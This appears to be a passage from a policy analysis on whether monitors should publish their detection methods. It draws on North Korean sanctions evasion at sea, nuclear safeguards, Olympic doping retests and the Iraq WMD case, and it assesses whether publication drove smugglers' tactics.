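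The monitor can publish its inspection rule without revealing its schedule. The rule is a rate, such as one shipment in four, and the schedule is the list of shipments that inspectors will open. A violator who had the list would cheat on the shipments that were not on it. The monitor can therefore publish the rate, choose the shipments by lot and keep its choices secret until inspectors arrive. Afterwards it can release the results of the draw so that governments can check that it kept to the rate. A monitor that made random checks of AI training could do the same.

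Real inspections miss some violations. If an inspection finds a violation only with probability *d*, the chance of being caught falls to *p* × *d*, and the monitor has to inspect at a rate above *g*/((*g* + *L*)*d*) to deter cheating. The table gives this break-even rate for a gain of 1.

| Loss if caught | Every inspection finds the violation | Four in five do | Half do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 25% | 40% |
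| 1 | 50% | 62.5% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 80% | 100% | No rate is enough |

Someone who favours secrecy can object that a monitor can safely announce its inspection rate but not its method, because violators who know the method will learn to pass inspections and *d* will fall. With a loss of 4, if *d* falls from 80 to 50 per cent, the monitor has to inspect 40 per cent of the time instead of 25, which it may be able to do. At that loss, if *d* falls below 20 per cent, even inspecting everything will not deter violations. Whether a monitor can safely publish its method therefore depends on how far *d* would fall and how severe the penalty is.

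Penalties in the North Korean trade were often light. The Prada's owners lost the use of their ship for at least four months, but the UN hadn't listed it. An owner who expects to pay only for a new name and a coat of paint is near the bottom row of the table, where detection has to be almost perfect. When a government blocks listings in the committee, it reduces the expected penalty for violations, and the monitor would need more inspections to compensate. We can't test the rule against the record at sea, because the Panel had no power to board ships at random and could inspect one only after a government had seized it.

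### Systems that don't depend on secrecy

Cryptographers settled a similar question long ago. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knew everything about the system except the key. Armies lose equipment and clerks defect, and an army can replace a key much faster than a system. Modern cryptographers go further and publish their ciphers so that other specialists can find the weaknesses before an enemy does.

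In an inspection scheme, the secretly drawn schedule serves as the key. If hackers stole it, the monitor could draw another the same day, but a stolen method might take years to replace.

Kerckhoffs's principle also helps explain what went wrong with American emissions testing. Publishing the drive cycle was consistent with the principle, but the test had no secret key, because every car ran the same pattern of speeds. If the agency had picked a pattern at random for each car from a published range of ordinary driving, Volkswagen's software would have found the test much harder to recognise, and carmakers would still have known what standard their engines had to meet.

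The comparison with ciphers does not cover everything a monitor uses, because a monitor cannot replace an informant the way it can replace a key. A ship's AIS signal also contains whatever the crew has entered, whereas a cipher gives the same output whoever operates it.

The nuclear test ban uses evidence that violators find much harder to manipulate. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for 321 monitoring stations and lists their locations in a public annex. Some stations record vibrations in the ground, while others record sound in the oceans or very low-frequency sound in the air, or sample the air for radioactive material. Seismologists have published methods for telling an explosion from an earthquake. A government planning a test can read all of this, but its bomb will still shake the ground, and stations in many countries will record the shock. India concealed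 its preparations from American satellites in 1998, but seismic stations around the world recorded the explosion on 11 May.

Knowing how the monitoring system works does help a tester somewhat. A bomb that explodes in a large underground cavity sends out a weaker signal, and the signal from a small enough bomb may be lost among natural vibrations. Two days after the first explosion, India announced two more tests, both smaller than a kiloton, and foreign seismologists could not find them in their records. Hiding the stations would not have helped much, because a tester who wants to stay below the detection threshold can use a smaller bomb. The treaty also provides for inspectors to visit the site of a suspicious event, but it has not entered into force, so no government has to let them in.

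## The case for publishing some parts and withholding others

A sanctions monitor cannot be as open as the test ban's planners, because some of its evidence depends on things a violator could cut off or avoid, such as a clerk in an oil broker's office or a patrol plane's usual route. Supporters of partial publication think the monitor should decide separately about each item in a file. It could publish the name of a smuggling ship, which a port needs and which tells the smuggler little, and withhold the clerk's name, which would help the smuggler but not the port. A single rule for the whole file would either expose the clerk or keep the ship's name from the port.

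### What the Panel printed and what it kept

The UN Panel of Experts split its files in roughly this way. Its March 2019 account of the Yuk Tung, the listed tanker that took its sister ship's identity, included a photograph of the tanker beside the Ocean Explorer on 28 October 2018. The Panel printed the AIS tracks of the Yuk Tung and its sister ship and credited them to commercial services, so a reader with a subscription could look them up. It also published the dubious Equatorial Guinea certificate and the names of the companies in the chain of sale. The annexes reproduced correspondence, including the Panel's letter recommending the proof-of-delivery clause to Hin Leong.

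The Panel left other details out of its account. It credited the photograph only to a "Member State", and the comparison of the ship's old and new paintwork to another unnamed government. It quoted one sentence of Hin Leong's December statement and noted that it had the correspondence on file. It identified the banks that had handled the payments only as American and Singaporean, and the insurer only as British. It did not explain how a government came to photograph the two tankers that day.

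A trader could learn enough from this to check the next tanker, but the smuggler also learned that his disguise had failed and that somebody had photographed the ship. He could make a fair guess at who it was, because the same report named four governments that had told the Panel about transfers at sea: Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The angle and sharpness of a photograph can also reveal what kind of camera took it. The label may have done more to protect the supplier from diplomatic trouble than to keep its equipment secret.

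The Panel had weaker evidence against the Russian tanker Patriot but was more candid about it. A member state had reported that the Patriot passed fuel to two North Korean tankers in January 2018. The Panel published the allegation and noted in a footnote that it had received no images of the transfers. It also printed Russia's answer that the ship's owner had chartered it out in July 2017 and could not have ordered the transfers. Readers can see that the allegation rests on one government's word and discount it accordingly.

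The Panel sometimes disclosed more about people than about ships. An unnamed government identified a North Korean bank's representative in China as a broker of oil transfers, and the Panel printed his date of birth and passport number. Banks need those details to recognise a customer, but he could also read them and apply for a new passport.

### Published goals and confidential results

The International Atomic Energy Agency has separated its rules from its results for decades. Anyone can read the rules, and IAEA (2022) provides a public glossary of inspection terms. One term, the "significant quantity", is roughly the amount of material from which a country could make a first bomb. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The agency aims to detect the loss of that much within a month if the material is almost ready for use in a weapon,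 within three months if it is in spent fuel, and within a year if it needs further enrichment.

The agency set its threshold near the amount needed for a bomb, so a government that used these figures to cheat and took 7 kilograms of plutonium would still be short of a bomb by the agency's estimate. It could take more the next month, so the agency also adds up what goes missing over a year. The threshold in the 2026 AIS study offers no such protection, because a tanker that stays just under it can still deliver its oil.

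Outsiders can also use published goals to criticize the agency, which they could not do if the goals were secret. Critics have long argued that a skilled designer can build a bomb with less than 8 kilograms of plutonium. Others have compared the goal with what inspectors can measure. Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to separate about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. If inspectors could measure that flow only to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so they would also need cameras, seals and other checks.

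The results for a particular country mostly stay with the agency and its governing board, while the public gets broad conclusions. The agency's standard inspection agreement requires it to protect industrial secrets and lets it publish even summary figures only with the consent of the country concerned. *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, in Nuclear Engineering International, reports the agency's conclusion that safeguarded material and facilities in India, Israel and Pakistan "remained in peaceful activities" that year. That conclusion does not cover anything the three countries keep away from inspectors, including the weapons programmes of India and Pakistan.

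A company would be reluctant to admit inspectors to its enrichment plant if they published the layout, so confidentiality helps inspectors get access. It also means that a reader cannot tell a thorough inspection from a perfunctory one. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives up some confidentiality when a case becomes serious. Its board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and by then the inspectors' reports on Iran were circulating widely.

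### Testing old samples with new methods

Anti-doping authorities publish their list of banned substances every year, and chemists describe many of the tests in scientific journals. An athlete who knows how long a test can detect a steroid can stop taking it in time. To counter this, the authorities store samples so they can retest them later. The International Olympic Committee has kept samples from every Games since Athens in 2004. The rules now allow retests for up to ten years, according to the International Testing Agency (ITA, 2023), which runs the Olympic anti-doping programme.

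The retests found far more than the original tests had.

| | Beijing 2008 | London 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Violations found during the Games | 7 | 9 |
| Stored samples tested again | 1,053 | 2,727 |
| Violations found by retesting | 65 | 73 |

The IOC's *Anti-doping rule violations during or after the Games* (2020) gives the counts during the Games and the retest count for Beijing. German Sport University Cologne's *IOC - Retests for Beijing 2008 and London 2012* gives the number of Beijing samples, and ITA (2022) reported the final London figures. The ITA chose its samples by risk, based on sport, athlete, country and any intelligence, so the rates do not apply to all competitors. Athletes lost 31 medals because of the London retests.

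Weightlifters fared worst. Kolliari-Turner, Oliver and colleagues (2021), in *Doping practices in international weightlifting*, counted 61 whom retests had caught from the two Games, 34 of them medallists. In one men's weight class in London, all three medallists failed. The retests worked like this:

1. The body breaks a steroid down into several compounds, which pass into the urine. Some disappear sooner than others.
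2. Laboratories at the time of the Games looked for the compounds they knew about, and athletes had stopped early enough for those to clear.
3. Chemists later identified compounds that last longer, which for some steroids doubled the period in which a test could detect them.
4. Laboratories took the old urine out of storage and looked for the newly identified compounds.

A weightlifter doping for the 2008 Beijing Olympics needed to know how long the drug's most persistent compound would stay detectable so that he could stop taking it in time. For the drugs that caught most of these athletes, chemists had not yet found that compound. Two steroids made up 83 per cent of the substances found in the weightlifters' retests. Chemists published work on the longer-lasting traces of one in 2012 and of the other in 2013. By then the Beijing samples had been in storage for years, so an athlete who read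 the papers could change what he took next but not the samples he had already given.

Publishing a detection method seems to reduce what it catches afterwards. The laboratory at the 2016 Games in Rio had the new steroid test from the start, but the IOC counted only eight violations during those Games. Retests had found ten more positives by January 2026, according to ITA (2026), and the agency announced another in March. Some athletes had probably switched drugs or stopped taking them earlier. But sports federations had also barred Russia's weightlifters and nearly all its track and field athletes from Rio, and Russians accounted for many of the earlier cases. We therefore can't tell from the drop in cases how much athletes adapted.

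Punishment by this route is slow. The Belarusian wrestler Soslan Daurov gave a sample on 12 August 2016, and a sports tribunal disqualified his 15th place on 18 September 2026, the ITA reported. An athlete's name and record last that long, but a shipowner's company may not. The Hong Kong firms that bought and sold the tanker Tianyou dissolved within months of the tanker's first known delivery to Nampo.

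The samples must also stay out of the cheats' reach. At the 2014 Winter Games in Sochi, Russian officials swapped athletes' urine for clean samples, passing the bottles through a hole in the laboratory wall. The laboratory's director, Grigory Rodchenkov, later described the scheme. He had co-written the 2012 paper on long-lasting steroid traces and helped invent the detection method, so he knew that the surest way to beat it was to replace the sample.

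Ship trackers can use the image archives of satellite companies, which shipowners do not control. C4ADS used old pictures to reconstruct the Kingsway's disguise three years later. A smuggler who studies today's analysis can plan around it, but he can't delete images that satellites have already taken.

Weightlifting also shows that some secrets are worth keeping and others are not. An independent investigation concluded that Tamás Aján, president of the sport's international federation, had breached the confidentiality of dates for unannounced tests, potentially tipping off athletes or their national teams. The federation had also delayed telling 18 Azerbaijani athletes that they had failed tests, and they won medals in the meantime. The test dates needed to be secret, so leaking them did damage. Keeping the failed tests secret mainly helped the officials who wanted to bury them.

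### Iraq and evidence that others could not check

The main objection to partial publication is that outsiders have to take the withheld part on trust. On 5 February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons and trying to build nuclear ones. He played intercepted conversations, showed satellite photographs and described what unnamed informants had reported. He assured the Council that every statement rested on "solid sources". Intelligence agencies rarely release this much, and the presentation closely followed the item-by-item approach by making findings and indicators public while withholding sources.

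The United States and its allies invaded six weeks later. Their search teams found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that Iraq had abandoned its nuclear programme in 1991. The claim about mobile biological laboratories had come mainly from an Iraqi defector. German intelligence had interviewed him, but American officers had not questioned him before the war. He later admitted that he had made up the claim.

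Other governments could test some of the evidence they did receive, but nobody on the Council could test the defector's account. Hans Blix, who led the UN's weapons inspectors, told the Council on 14 February that the truck movements in one set of photographs might have been routine. The United States had also given the International Atomic Energy Agency documents about an alleged Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger, a claim Powell had left out of his speech. Within about a month the agency told the Council that the documents were not authentic.

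These corrections did not stop the war, so checkable evidence did not guarantee a good decision. Partial release may even have made things worse, because the photographs and recordings lent credibility to the claims that rested only on an interview. A monitor can reduce this danger by marking what kind of evidence supports each claim, as the Panel did with the Patriot, though the labels only show readers how much they are taking on trust.

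### Checking what the public cannot see

One proposed remedy is to let experts from several countries examine the secret material and report whether it supports the finding. South Korea tried something close to this after an explosion sank its warship Cheonan in March 2010, killing 46 sailors. It brought in specialists from the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden. In May the group concluded that a North Korean torpedo had sunk the ship, and it publicly displayed recovered torpedo parts. Russia sent its own experts and never endorsed the conclusion. In July the Security Council condemned the attack without naming North Korea as the attacker.

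Three of the four foreign teams came from South Korea's close partners, which made the finding easier for Moscow and Beijing to dismiss. The Panel was better balanced, and a Russian and a Chinese expert signed its March 2019 report. Their signatures didn't oblige their governments to act on it, and Russia eventually abolished the Panel, but neither government could say that its national had been excluded.

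Experts with security clearances inside the American government did examine the Iraqi evidence in 2002. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, and Energy Department specialists doubted that certain aluminium tubes were for enriching uranium. The government released the bureau's full dissent only in July 2003, after the invasion. Review by cleared experts therefore does little good unless they can publish their disagreements. They would also need to question the source directly, since a panel reading summaries of the defector's interviews might have found them convincing.

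Another remedy is to publish the withheld material after a fixed time. The declassified e-mails about India's test site, released long after the event, showed historians how unsure the American analysts had been. An official who knows his evidence will become public in five years has a reason to be careful now. But the Iraq disclosures came too late for the Council, and delayed release works poorly for a source still in use. Delay suits ship cases better, because a wrong listing can be reversed and a photograph loses most of its sensitivity once the voyage is over. The Panel already reported with some delay, publishing its account of the Yuk Tung's October transfer about four months later.

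A monitor can also seal its evidence and publish a fingerprint of it. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file. Changing a single pixel of a photograph produces a completely different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the photograph. The monitor would proceed as follows:

1. It puts the evidence for one finding into a file and adds a long random number.
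2. It computes the fingerprint and publishes it alongside the finding.
3. It gives copies of the file to custodians in more than one country.
4. When a court or review panel opens the file, anyone present can compute the fingerprint again and compare.

The random number matters because some evidence is easy to guess. Without it, if the file held only a ship's seven-digit IMO number, a smuggler could compute the fingerprints of all ten million possibilities on a laptop and find the match. The monitor should also make a separate fingerprint for each item, so that it can reveal a photograph without revealing the informant's statement.

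A matching fingerprint proves that nobody has altered the evidence since the accusation, but not that the evidence was true. A sealed record of the Iraqi defector's interviews would have matched even though his claims were false. Sealing is most useful against a government that accuses the monitor of inventing its case afterwards. It also makes expert review and delayed release more credible, because readers know that the reviewers saw the original file.

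In 2003 the Council lacked time and a way to question the informant, and none of these devices would have provided either. For a decision as grave as war, a claim that rests mainly on an undisclosed source probably shouldn't count as a finding. Refusing a tanker entry to a port is a smaller, reversible step, so a sealed photograph and a mixed panel of experts may be enough to justify it.

The table sorts the contents of a file by what outsiders and a violator would each gain from each item. The last column follows from the cases above. A monitor with only one good method might reasonably be more cautious about the fourth row.

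| Item | Who gains from its release | What the violator learns | When to release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Ports, registries, insurers and banks, which can refuse the ship; the accused, who can answer | That his ship is known, which a port may tell him anyway | Once the accused has had a chance to reply |
| Indicator | Traders and insurers who screen ships | Which behaviour attracts attention | At once, if honest operators can easily avoid it |
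| Threshold | Governments judging compliance, and critics of the monitor | How much he can do without setting off an alarm | At once, if the harm begins near the threshold |
| Procedure | Other analysts, courts and sceptical governments | What he must falsify next time | Once the evidence is in storage, or if falsifying it is slow and expensive |
| Schedule | Almost nobody beforehand; auditors afterwards | When to behave | After the inspections |
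| Source | Sceptical governments and historians | Whom to silence, or which sensor to avoid | To cleared experts first; to the public only if the monitor can replace it |

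## Whether publication caused the changes at sea

The case for secrecy depends on smugglers having changed their tactics because they read how investigators had caught them. If they did, a monitor that publishes its methods gives up some future detections. But the smugglers may have changed because ports turned their ships away and patrol planes flew over them, in which case a monitor that published nothing would have faced much the same tactics.

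The UN Panel of Experts described AIS silence, laundered numbers and the Yuk Tung's disguise only after crews were already using them, so its reports could not have caused those tactics. It is plausible that the earlier reports indirectly pushed crews towards false signals by treating AIS silence as suspicious, but the smugglers were under several other pressures in the same years.

### Listings, bans, patrols and a closed border

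The 1718 Committee listed Ocean Maritime Management, the company that operated the Chong Chon Gang, on 28 July 2014, less than five months after the UN Panel of Experts published its account of the ship. Most of the eight ships that later took new names and left out their IMO numbers belonged to that company. The Panel wrote in 2016 that the company "continues to operate and adapt since its designation". It dated the adaptation from the listing, which makes sense because a listing, unlike a report alone, can close ports to a shipowner.

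The 2017 bans changed the trade more than any report did. North Korea had been selling coal through Chinese ports, and the Panel called transfers at sea the country's main way of evading the ban. That September, the United States added its own penalty. According to *North Korea*, a guide to the rules from the ship insurer West P&I, a ship that calls at a North Korean port or takes part in a transfer linked to the country may not enter any American port for 180 days, even if someone else buys or charters it. An owner with American customers would want to hide a visit to Nampo whether or not investigators published anything.

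Crews learn directly from patrols that they are being watched. New Zealand has sent aircraft and ships to the region since 2018, the year the Yuk Tung was disguised. In 2026 it sent a frigate, the Te Mana, for the first time. The frigate covered about 180,000 square nautical miles, monitored seven vessels of interest and broadcast 60 deterrence messages by radio, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Zealand Conducts UN Patrol Targeting North Korean Sanctions Avoidance*. Earlier that year, a New Zealand patrol plane had spotted a possible illegal transfer, and the government reported 35 suspicious vessels to the United Nations, according to Daily Tribune's *NZ flags possible N. Korea sanctions breach* (2026). A captain who has heard one of those radio messages has a reason to meet his next customer after dark, even if he has never read a UN report.

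Chinese enforcement also mattered, because crews have less need to disguise their ships where officials look away. Nichols counted eight North Korean ships in the picture taken off Ningbo-Zhoushan in October 2019 and saw it as a sign of lax enforcement, because China was obliged to inspect their cargo (*Photos capture North Korea ships sanctions busting in Chinese waters*). Andrew Boling, the C4ADS analyst who studied identity laundering, told Radio Free Asia in 2023 that China had once enforced the sanctions but that undisguised trade had been growing in recent years. He added that transfers at sea may give Chinese officials some plausible deniability (*Ships sanctioned for trade with North Korea remain active*). If he is right, some transfers served to protect Chinese officials as much as to hide the ships.

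North Korea closed its borders in early 2020. Its fuel trade was still recovering from pandemic lows in the second quarter of 2022, according to NK Pro's *North Korea ramps up fuel trade in second quarter from pandemic lows*. Visits to Russian ports also stopped until the cargo ship Kum Ya arrived at Nakhodka, the first such visit by a North Korean vessel in almost three years, according to NK Pro's *North Korean ship linked to sanctions evasion makes rare visit*. A tactic may therefore have become rarer in those years simply because ships made fewer voyages.

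### The Yuk Tung in the spring of 2018

The Yuk Tung, which bought fuel while broadcasting its sister ship's number, looks more like a response to publication than any other early case. Investigators had treated AIS silence as a warning sign, and the tanker kept transmitting. But too much happened to its owners and suppliers within a few months to tell whether publication caused the change.

| Date | Event |
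|---|---|
| Since 2014 | Panel reports describe ships that switch off AIS |
| January 2018 | The Yuk Tung makes a transfer to a North Korean tanker |
| February to June 2018 | The Panel promotes the AIS switch-off clause to companies and governments |
| 30 March 2018 | The 1718 Committee lists the tanker and its owner |
| 10 May 2018 | The Panel writes to the oil trader Hin Leong recommending a proof-of-delivery clause |
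| 22 May 2018 | First known false broadcast |

The listing closed ports to the tanker, which is enough to explain why it needed another identity. Switching off the transponder would have hidden its position, but a ship without an acceptable name and papers could hardly have bought fuel through a Singapore trader.

Publication might explain a smaller choice, the operators' decision to keep the transponder on. They could have used the false papers and left it off, as so many others did, but they may have kept it on in case a supplier's contract contained the switch-off clause. The Panel's reports would then have influenced the false signal through the clause. However, only a minority of traders had adopted the clause, and the Panel didn't say whether Hin Leong was one of them. The May letter probably came too late to matter, since the Panel thought the operators had planned the disguise carefully.

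The New Konk gives a slightly cleaner test, because the UN appears to have listed no ships after October 2018, so a UN listing can't explain why the tanker stopped using its own numbers in October 2019. Exposure is a plausible reason, since a government had photographed the tanker during a transfer that June. But the operators could have learned about the photograph from a patrol plane overhead or an official's question, and national governments were still listing ships on their own.

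### Other reasons for switching off AIS

Switching off AIS is the most common tactic and the hardest to interpret. The brokers who asked an oil supplier to switch it off in 2017 wanted to hide illegal fishing from fisheries inspectors, not to evade sanctions. Planet's *Study Utilizes Satellite Data to Expose Illegal Fishing in North Korean Waters* reports that researchers at Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit that tracks fishing boats, found widespread illegal fishing in the waters between the Koreas, Japan and Russia. A gap in one tanker's track in those seas is therefore weak evidence that its crew was smuggling for North Korea, and even weaker evidence that the crew was reacting to the Panel.

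Some ships stop transmitting their positions even on voyages that UN sanctions allow. UN resolutions let a Russian company, RasonConTrans, ship Russian coal through the North Korean port of Rason. Sokolin (2026) reports in *North Korean illicit coal exports rising due to lax sanctions monitoring* that the bulk carrier Jianxin Phoenix made at least seven visits there between May and August 2024. It repeatedly stopped transmitting before it reached Rason and started again on the way to China, although the Russian embassy later spoke publicly about its part in the trade. Human rights researchers in Seoul suspect that the crew was hiding North Korean coal mixed in with the Russian coal. The crew may instead have been hiding the visits themselves, because the American rule covers any call at a North Korean port, whatever the cargo.

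Other ships broke the sanctions and kept transmitting. C4ADS used satellite images and AIS data to track hundreds of vessels that it suspected of dredging and carrying North Korean sand between March and August 2019 (*Against the Grain*). By then the Panel had been describing disabled transponders for five years. If these crews were worried about exposure, many of them still didn't take the easy step of switching off their transponders.

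### New tactics and newly noticed ones

The dates in the record show when somebody noticed a tactic, and smugglers may have used it for years before that. In September 2021 Reuters reported that smugglers "have turned to schemes to create fraudulent identities" (published in The Star as *Smugglers fake ship identities to evade North Korea sanctions*, 2021). But the earliest known case dates from 2017, a satellite of the imaging company Planet photographed two ships laundering their identities in the Taiwanese port of Keelung in 2018, and the Panel reported laundered identities in 2019. Dating the change from the 2021 story would therefore place it nearly four years too late.

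Better detection can create the appearance of a trend where none exists. Suppose ten ships launder their identities every year from 2016 on. Monitors don't know what to look for at first and find none in 2016 or 2017. After an early case shows them how the tactic works, they find one ship in 2018 and three in 2019. On a chart, the tactic would seem to spread after monitors began to write about it, although the number of ships using it hadn't changed.

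Publication can worsen this bias, because a published method helps other analysts find further cases. C4ADS's count of 11 laundered ships in 2021 came after the Panel had described the practice. The bias can also hide successful evasion. If crews replaced a published tactic with one that nobody has discovered, the record would show only the decline, and publication would look like a deterrent. The cargo ships that North Korea reportedly refitted to carry fuel nearly escaped notice, and investigators learned of them only from a government's tip.

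New Zealand's patrols cover the Yellow Sea and the East China Sea, so their sightings can't show what happens elsewhere. Satellite cameras can't see through cloud, which often covers the Korean peninsula in summer, as NK News' *Imagery reveals near-constant activity at North Korean coal terminal in October* points out, so fewer sightings in July than in October may mean only that July was cloudier.

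Motives are even harder to establish from satellite images. NK News reported that Chinese ships had gathered unusually far from Nampo, and suggested that they were avoiding the usual meeting areas to escape attention. Yet at least three of them, anchored close together about 56 kilometres from the port, were visible on MarineTraffic, a commercial tracking website. Their crews may have been trying to avoid satellites but forgotten to turn off their transponders, or they may have had an ordinary reason to wait there.

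### After the Panel closed

The end of the Panel's mandate in April 2024 looks like a natural experiment. If published investigations had been driving ships into hiding, some of them should have stopped hiding after the mandate ended.

In June 2026 the Citizens' Alliance for North Korean Human Rights (NKHR), a group in Seoul, published *Sailing Sanctions* with the British research group Data Desk. The researchers used satellite images to count ships longer than 80 metres at five major North Korean ports, and ship-tracking data to follow sanctioned vessels.

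| Measure | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sightings of large ships at five ports | 783 | 3,756 |
| Sightings at Nampo alone | 554 | More than 3,000 |
| Foreign port calls by sanctioned ships | 4 | 25 |

Lloyd's List's *North Korea's sanctioned fleet more active after UN watchdog goes dark* reports that they also recorded 91 suspected ship-to-ship transfers in 2025, the most in 11 years, though the sanctioned fleet had hardly grown. NKHR linked the rise to the end of the Panel, but it could also have other causes. The three measures need to be considered separately.

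More satellite pictures could explain part of the rise in sightings at Nampo. A sighting is one ship in one picture, so if a port has ten large ships on an average day, 55 clear pictures produce 550 sightings and 300 produce 3,000. NK News' *Six month time-lapse shows continued activity at North Korean coal terminals* reports that Planet's satellites took more than 70 images of Nampo's coal terminal in the first half of 2019, or about 140 a year. Even a clear picture every day in 2025 would have multiplied the sightings by only about 2.6. The count rose more than fivefold, so traffic at Nampo probably at least doubled. This estimate assumes that the researchers had as many pictures for 2019 as NK News did and used no more than one a day. If they had fewer for 2019, imagery could explain more of the rise.

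The sightings include every large cargo ship, whatever it carried (DZRH News, *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses*, 2026). South Korea's intelligence service put coal exports for 2025 at 1.5 million tons (The Korea Times, *N. Korea exports 1.5 mil. tons of coal in 2025 despite sanctions*, 2026). That is less than half the 3.7 million tons that the Panel published as an estimate for the first eight months of 2019, though the two figures come from different sources and may not be comparable. NKHR called the South Korean figure a "bare minimum", since fewer than 40 large bulk carriers a year could move that much. Still, there is much better evidence that the port became busier than that the coal trade grew.

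Russia began supplying North Korea with more fuel and buying its weapons before it vetoed the Panel's renewal. NK Pro's *Russian oil streams into North Korea's main port amid cooperation in Ukraine* reports more than 20 North Korean tankers at Nampo on multiple dates in the months it covers, a level first reached in spring 2023. The law firm Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2025) cites the successor monitoring team's finding that North Korea has sent Russia over 20,000 containers of munitions and related goods since September 2023, at first by rail and then by sea. The South Korean central bank estimated that the North's economy grew by 3.1 per cent in 2023 and 3.7 per cent in 2024, its fastest rate in eight years (ABC Color's *El comercio de carbón de Corea del Norte se intensifica* (2026)). This growth and the trade with Russia would have made North Korea's ports busier even if the Panel had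 continued.

The dates also count partly against weaker enforcement as an explanation. 38 North's *Coal Exports from Rason at Highest Levels in Years* (2025) describes coal stocks at one port that seemed to shrink during the pandemic and began to grow in late 2023, as more bulk carriers arrived. Large ships routinely loaded there from February 2024, a month before the veto. Chinese vessels made up 3.4 per cent of recorded calls by foreign-flagged ships in 2015 and 92.9 per cent in 2018, according to Segye Ilbo's *北 상업선, 코로나 후 5배 넘게 포착*. In 2025 they made 29 of 32. Chinese dominance of the trade therefore dates from the years when the Panel was most active.

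Enforcement had been weakening for years before the Panel closed. The UN had stopped listing ships, and the Security Council had not tightened the fuel limits after North Korea's long-range missile tests in 2022. But the rise in foreign port calls by sanctioned ships is harder to explain by imagery or a growing economy alone. Port officials have to let such ships in, and they may have become more willing to do so after the veto. Reuters reported, in a story carried by DZRH News, that these calls became more frequent after UN oversight collapsed. Yearly figures would show whether the increase began in 2024 or in 2022, when North Korean ships were starting to travel again.

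Even if the Panel's closure did increase the trade, that wouldn't show that publication had been limiting it. The closure also ended the Panel's private letters, ship inspections and listing proposals, while the successor team, the Open Source Centre and NKHR have all published since. NKHR and Data Desk released a database of 47 high-risk ships with their study, according to VOA.

Concealment did not clearly fall. The Korea Times' *N. Korea's port activity jumps fivefold since 2019, suggesting illicit coal trade* (2026) reports that only 14 to 33 per cent of the ships in the satellite pictures appeared in AIS records. The researchers attributed the gap to ships switching off their AIS. Receivers may have missed some signals, but that is unlikely to explain why at least two thirds of the ships were absent from the records. Lloyd's List likewise found that most sea trade between North Korea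 and Russia still took place with no AIS signal or a false one. The Hong Kong-owned De Yi had used the same tactic while the Panel still existed. VOA reported that in March 2024 the ship switched off its AIS, sailed to waters near Nampo and took on about 4,500 tons of coal from the North Korean ship Tok Song, which was not transmitting either.

The rise in foreign port calls could reflect less hiding, since the researchers took those calls from ship-tracking data. The total would miss a sanctioned ship's visit to China in 2019 with its transponder off but include the same visit in 2025 with it on. Some of the 21 additional calls may be the kind of voyage that ships used to hide. But suspected transfers at sea also rose, and ships that no longer felt a need to hide would have less reason to transfer cargo in open water.

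A ship can also transmit its position as part of a disguise. *Uptick in North Korean ships at Russian port suggests coal smuggling scheme* (Sokolin, 2026) reports that at least 13 North Korean ships, several under sanctions, broadcast their positions near a coal terminal in the Russian Far East in the autumn of 2026. Sokolin suspects an operation to conceal coal exports or other shipments. A ship seen near a Russian terminal can more easily claim that its coal is Russian.

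That would be an old tactic. North Korea sent coal through Russian ports such as Kholmsk in 2017, and the Panel was reporting it by 2018. South Korea indicted four people and five companies that December for importing 29,843 tons of the coal, along with coal briquettes and pig iron. If Sokolin is right, neither publication nor prosecution has ended the practice.

### How closely the evidence ties each tactic to publication

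In the table below, "none" means that the tactic began before publication or that ships moved in the opposite direction afterwards. "Weak" means that something else explains the tactic at least as well. "Moderate" means that the evidence shows a plausible way for what monitors published to have influenced what crews did. No tactic is rated "strong", which would require a smuggler's own account or a comparison with ships that nobody had exposed.

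| Tactic | Timing | Main rival explanation | Link to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off AIS | Before the Panel's 2014 account, and ever since | Port bans, illegal fishing, the American 180-day rule | None |
| New names, missing IMO numbers | After the operator's listing in 2014 | The listing | Weak |
| Laundered IMO numbers | From December 2017, before the Panel's account | Listings and refusals by ports | Weak |
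| Sister ship's identity | May 2018, after years of reports on AIS silence | The listing seven weeks earlier | Weak for the identity, moderate for keeping AIS on |
| False positions | New Konk, 2023 | Screening by insurers and ports | Moderate |
| Night and shorter transfers | At night by February 2018 | Patrol aircraft | Weak |
| Small unregistered boats | By June 2018 | Cheap and already in the area | Weak |
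| Moving out of the Gulf of Tonkin | During 2019 | Shorter voyages, tolerant Chinese ports | Weak |
| Direct delivery to Nampo | Grew after the Panel published images of the terminal | Efficiency | None |
| Scrapping exposed tankers | 2022 and 2023, after the Panel named them | Old age | Moderate |
| Passing coal off as Russian | 2017, and suspected again in 2026 | Russian tolerance | None |

Publication is most strongly linked to the false signals, through its effect on the shipping industry. If Raymaker and colleagues are right that crews falsify positions to get past insurers and ports, the smugglers were responding to companies that had started to check, as the Panel had wanted. Keeping the indicator secret would have prevented the false signals, but it would also have prevented the checks.

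UN listing explains the new identities and the replacement of old ships better than publication does. Fewer than 10 of the 160 ships recorded in 2024 were under sanctions, although the UN had listed more than 50, according to The Korea Daily's *North Korea accelerates illegal ship acquisitions to evade sanctions, replacing older fleet*. Operators replaced ships that had become hard to use. Listing is a weaker explanation for scrapping, because the scrapped tankers had appeared in the Panel's investigations while the UN was making no new listings. But no one has compared them with tankers of the same age that the Panel never mentioned.

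### The data that would settle it

Analysts would first need better counts. Tearline's *Quantifying Increases in Maritime Activity in Information-Denied Environments Using Open-Source SAR Data* describes an automated way to count large vessels at Nampo in satellite radar images. Radar works through cloud and at night, and regular passes would let analysts report the average number of ships per image. That would remove most of the doubt about the fivefold rise. Analysts would also need complete years to compare. The Asan Institute, a South Korean think tank, found that official estimates for 2018 stopped in August and those for 2019 in October, so it had to project the remaining months from the earlier ones. Figures for trade with China are no more reliable, and the National Committee on North Korea's *China-DPRK Trade* treats them only as a guide to broad trends.

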